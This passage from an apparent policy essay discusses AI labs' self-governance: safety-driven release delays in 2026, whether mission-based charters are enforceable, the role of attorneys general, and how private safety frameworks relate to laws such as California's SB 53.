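The delays of 2026 are the best evidence that overseers have some freedom despite competition. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety tests, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay. Companies can evidently wait some weeks, which can be enough time to repair a safeguard. But no leading lab is known to have given up a hugely profitable model for a year, and the sceptics are probably right about sacrifices on that scale.

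Tallarita expected investors to favour companies that left open how much profit they would sacrifice. Anthropic's charter leaves that open, so its successful share sale is consistent with his prediction.

### Is "benefit humanity" definite enough to enforce?

In its original certificate of incorporation, OpenAI said it would seek to open its technology to the public "when applicable". Tallarita points out that this left the timing to the board. A more careful contract could ban particular transactions, such as granting stock options to executives. But no contract can guarantee a future director's character or specify when to dismiss a chief executive. Fried and Reiter add that a goal this open-ended makes it impossible to reward overseers for pursuing it well.

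A vague duty can still be enforced when the violation is clear. Courts have long enforced broad charitable purposes, at least against trustees who plainly ignore them. A vague mission can also lead to precise rules. OpenAI's charter bars directors from weighing shareholders' interests in safety decisions, and Anthropic named two uses of Claude that it would not allow the Pentagon. Someone could tell whether the companies had broken these rules without deciding what benefits humanity.

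Enforcement depends just as much on who is willing to act. In 2024 Tallarita asked AI companies to be as transparent as listed companies, and Anthropic's prospectus has since disclosed much of what he wanted. He also thought attorneys general were too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. California's suit against OpenAI shows that an attorney general will take on a large AI company, although the suit does not enforce OpenAI's mission. Attorneys general can also relax the promises they have the power to enforce. Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure was getting in the way of a listing.

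### Does self-governance delay regulation or prepare for it?

Companies that appear to govern themselves well may persuade legislators that there is no hurry to regulate. Tallarita warns that relying on such companies could be "a fatal mistake". Gatti accepts good governance as a help during a transition, but wants governments to move on to controls like those on nuclear and biological hazards, partly because the right to control an AI system may be of little use if nobody can switch it off.

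Companies also try to shape the laws that would replace their own rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than the Frontier Act, on which it was based, in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think the draft clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. According to The Next Web, Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and said the company would rewrite it.

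But private rules have also given legislators something to copy. California's SB 53 requires the kind of safety framework that Anthropic and OpenAI first published in 2023. The law would have been harder to write if no company had tried the idea first. It also has the same main weakness as the private rules, which is that each developer writes its own framework.

Nobody can know how quickly governments would have acted if the companies had promised nothing. So far, self-governance seems to have helped governments work out what developers should disclose, but it has helped them much less in deciding which models a developer may not build or release.
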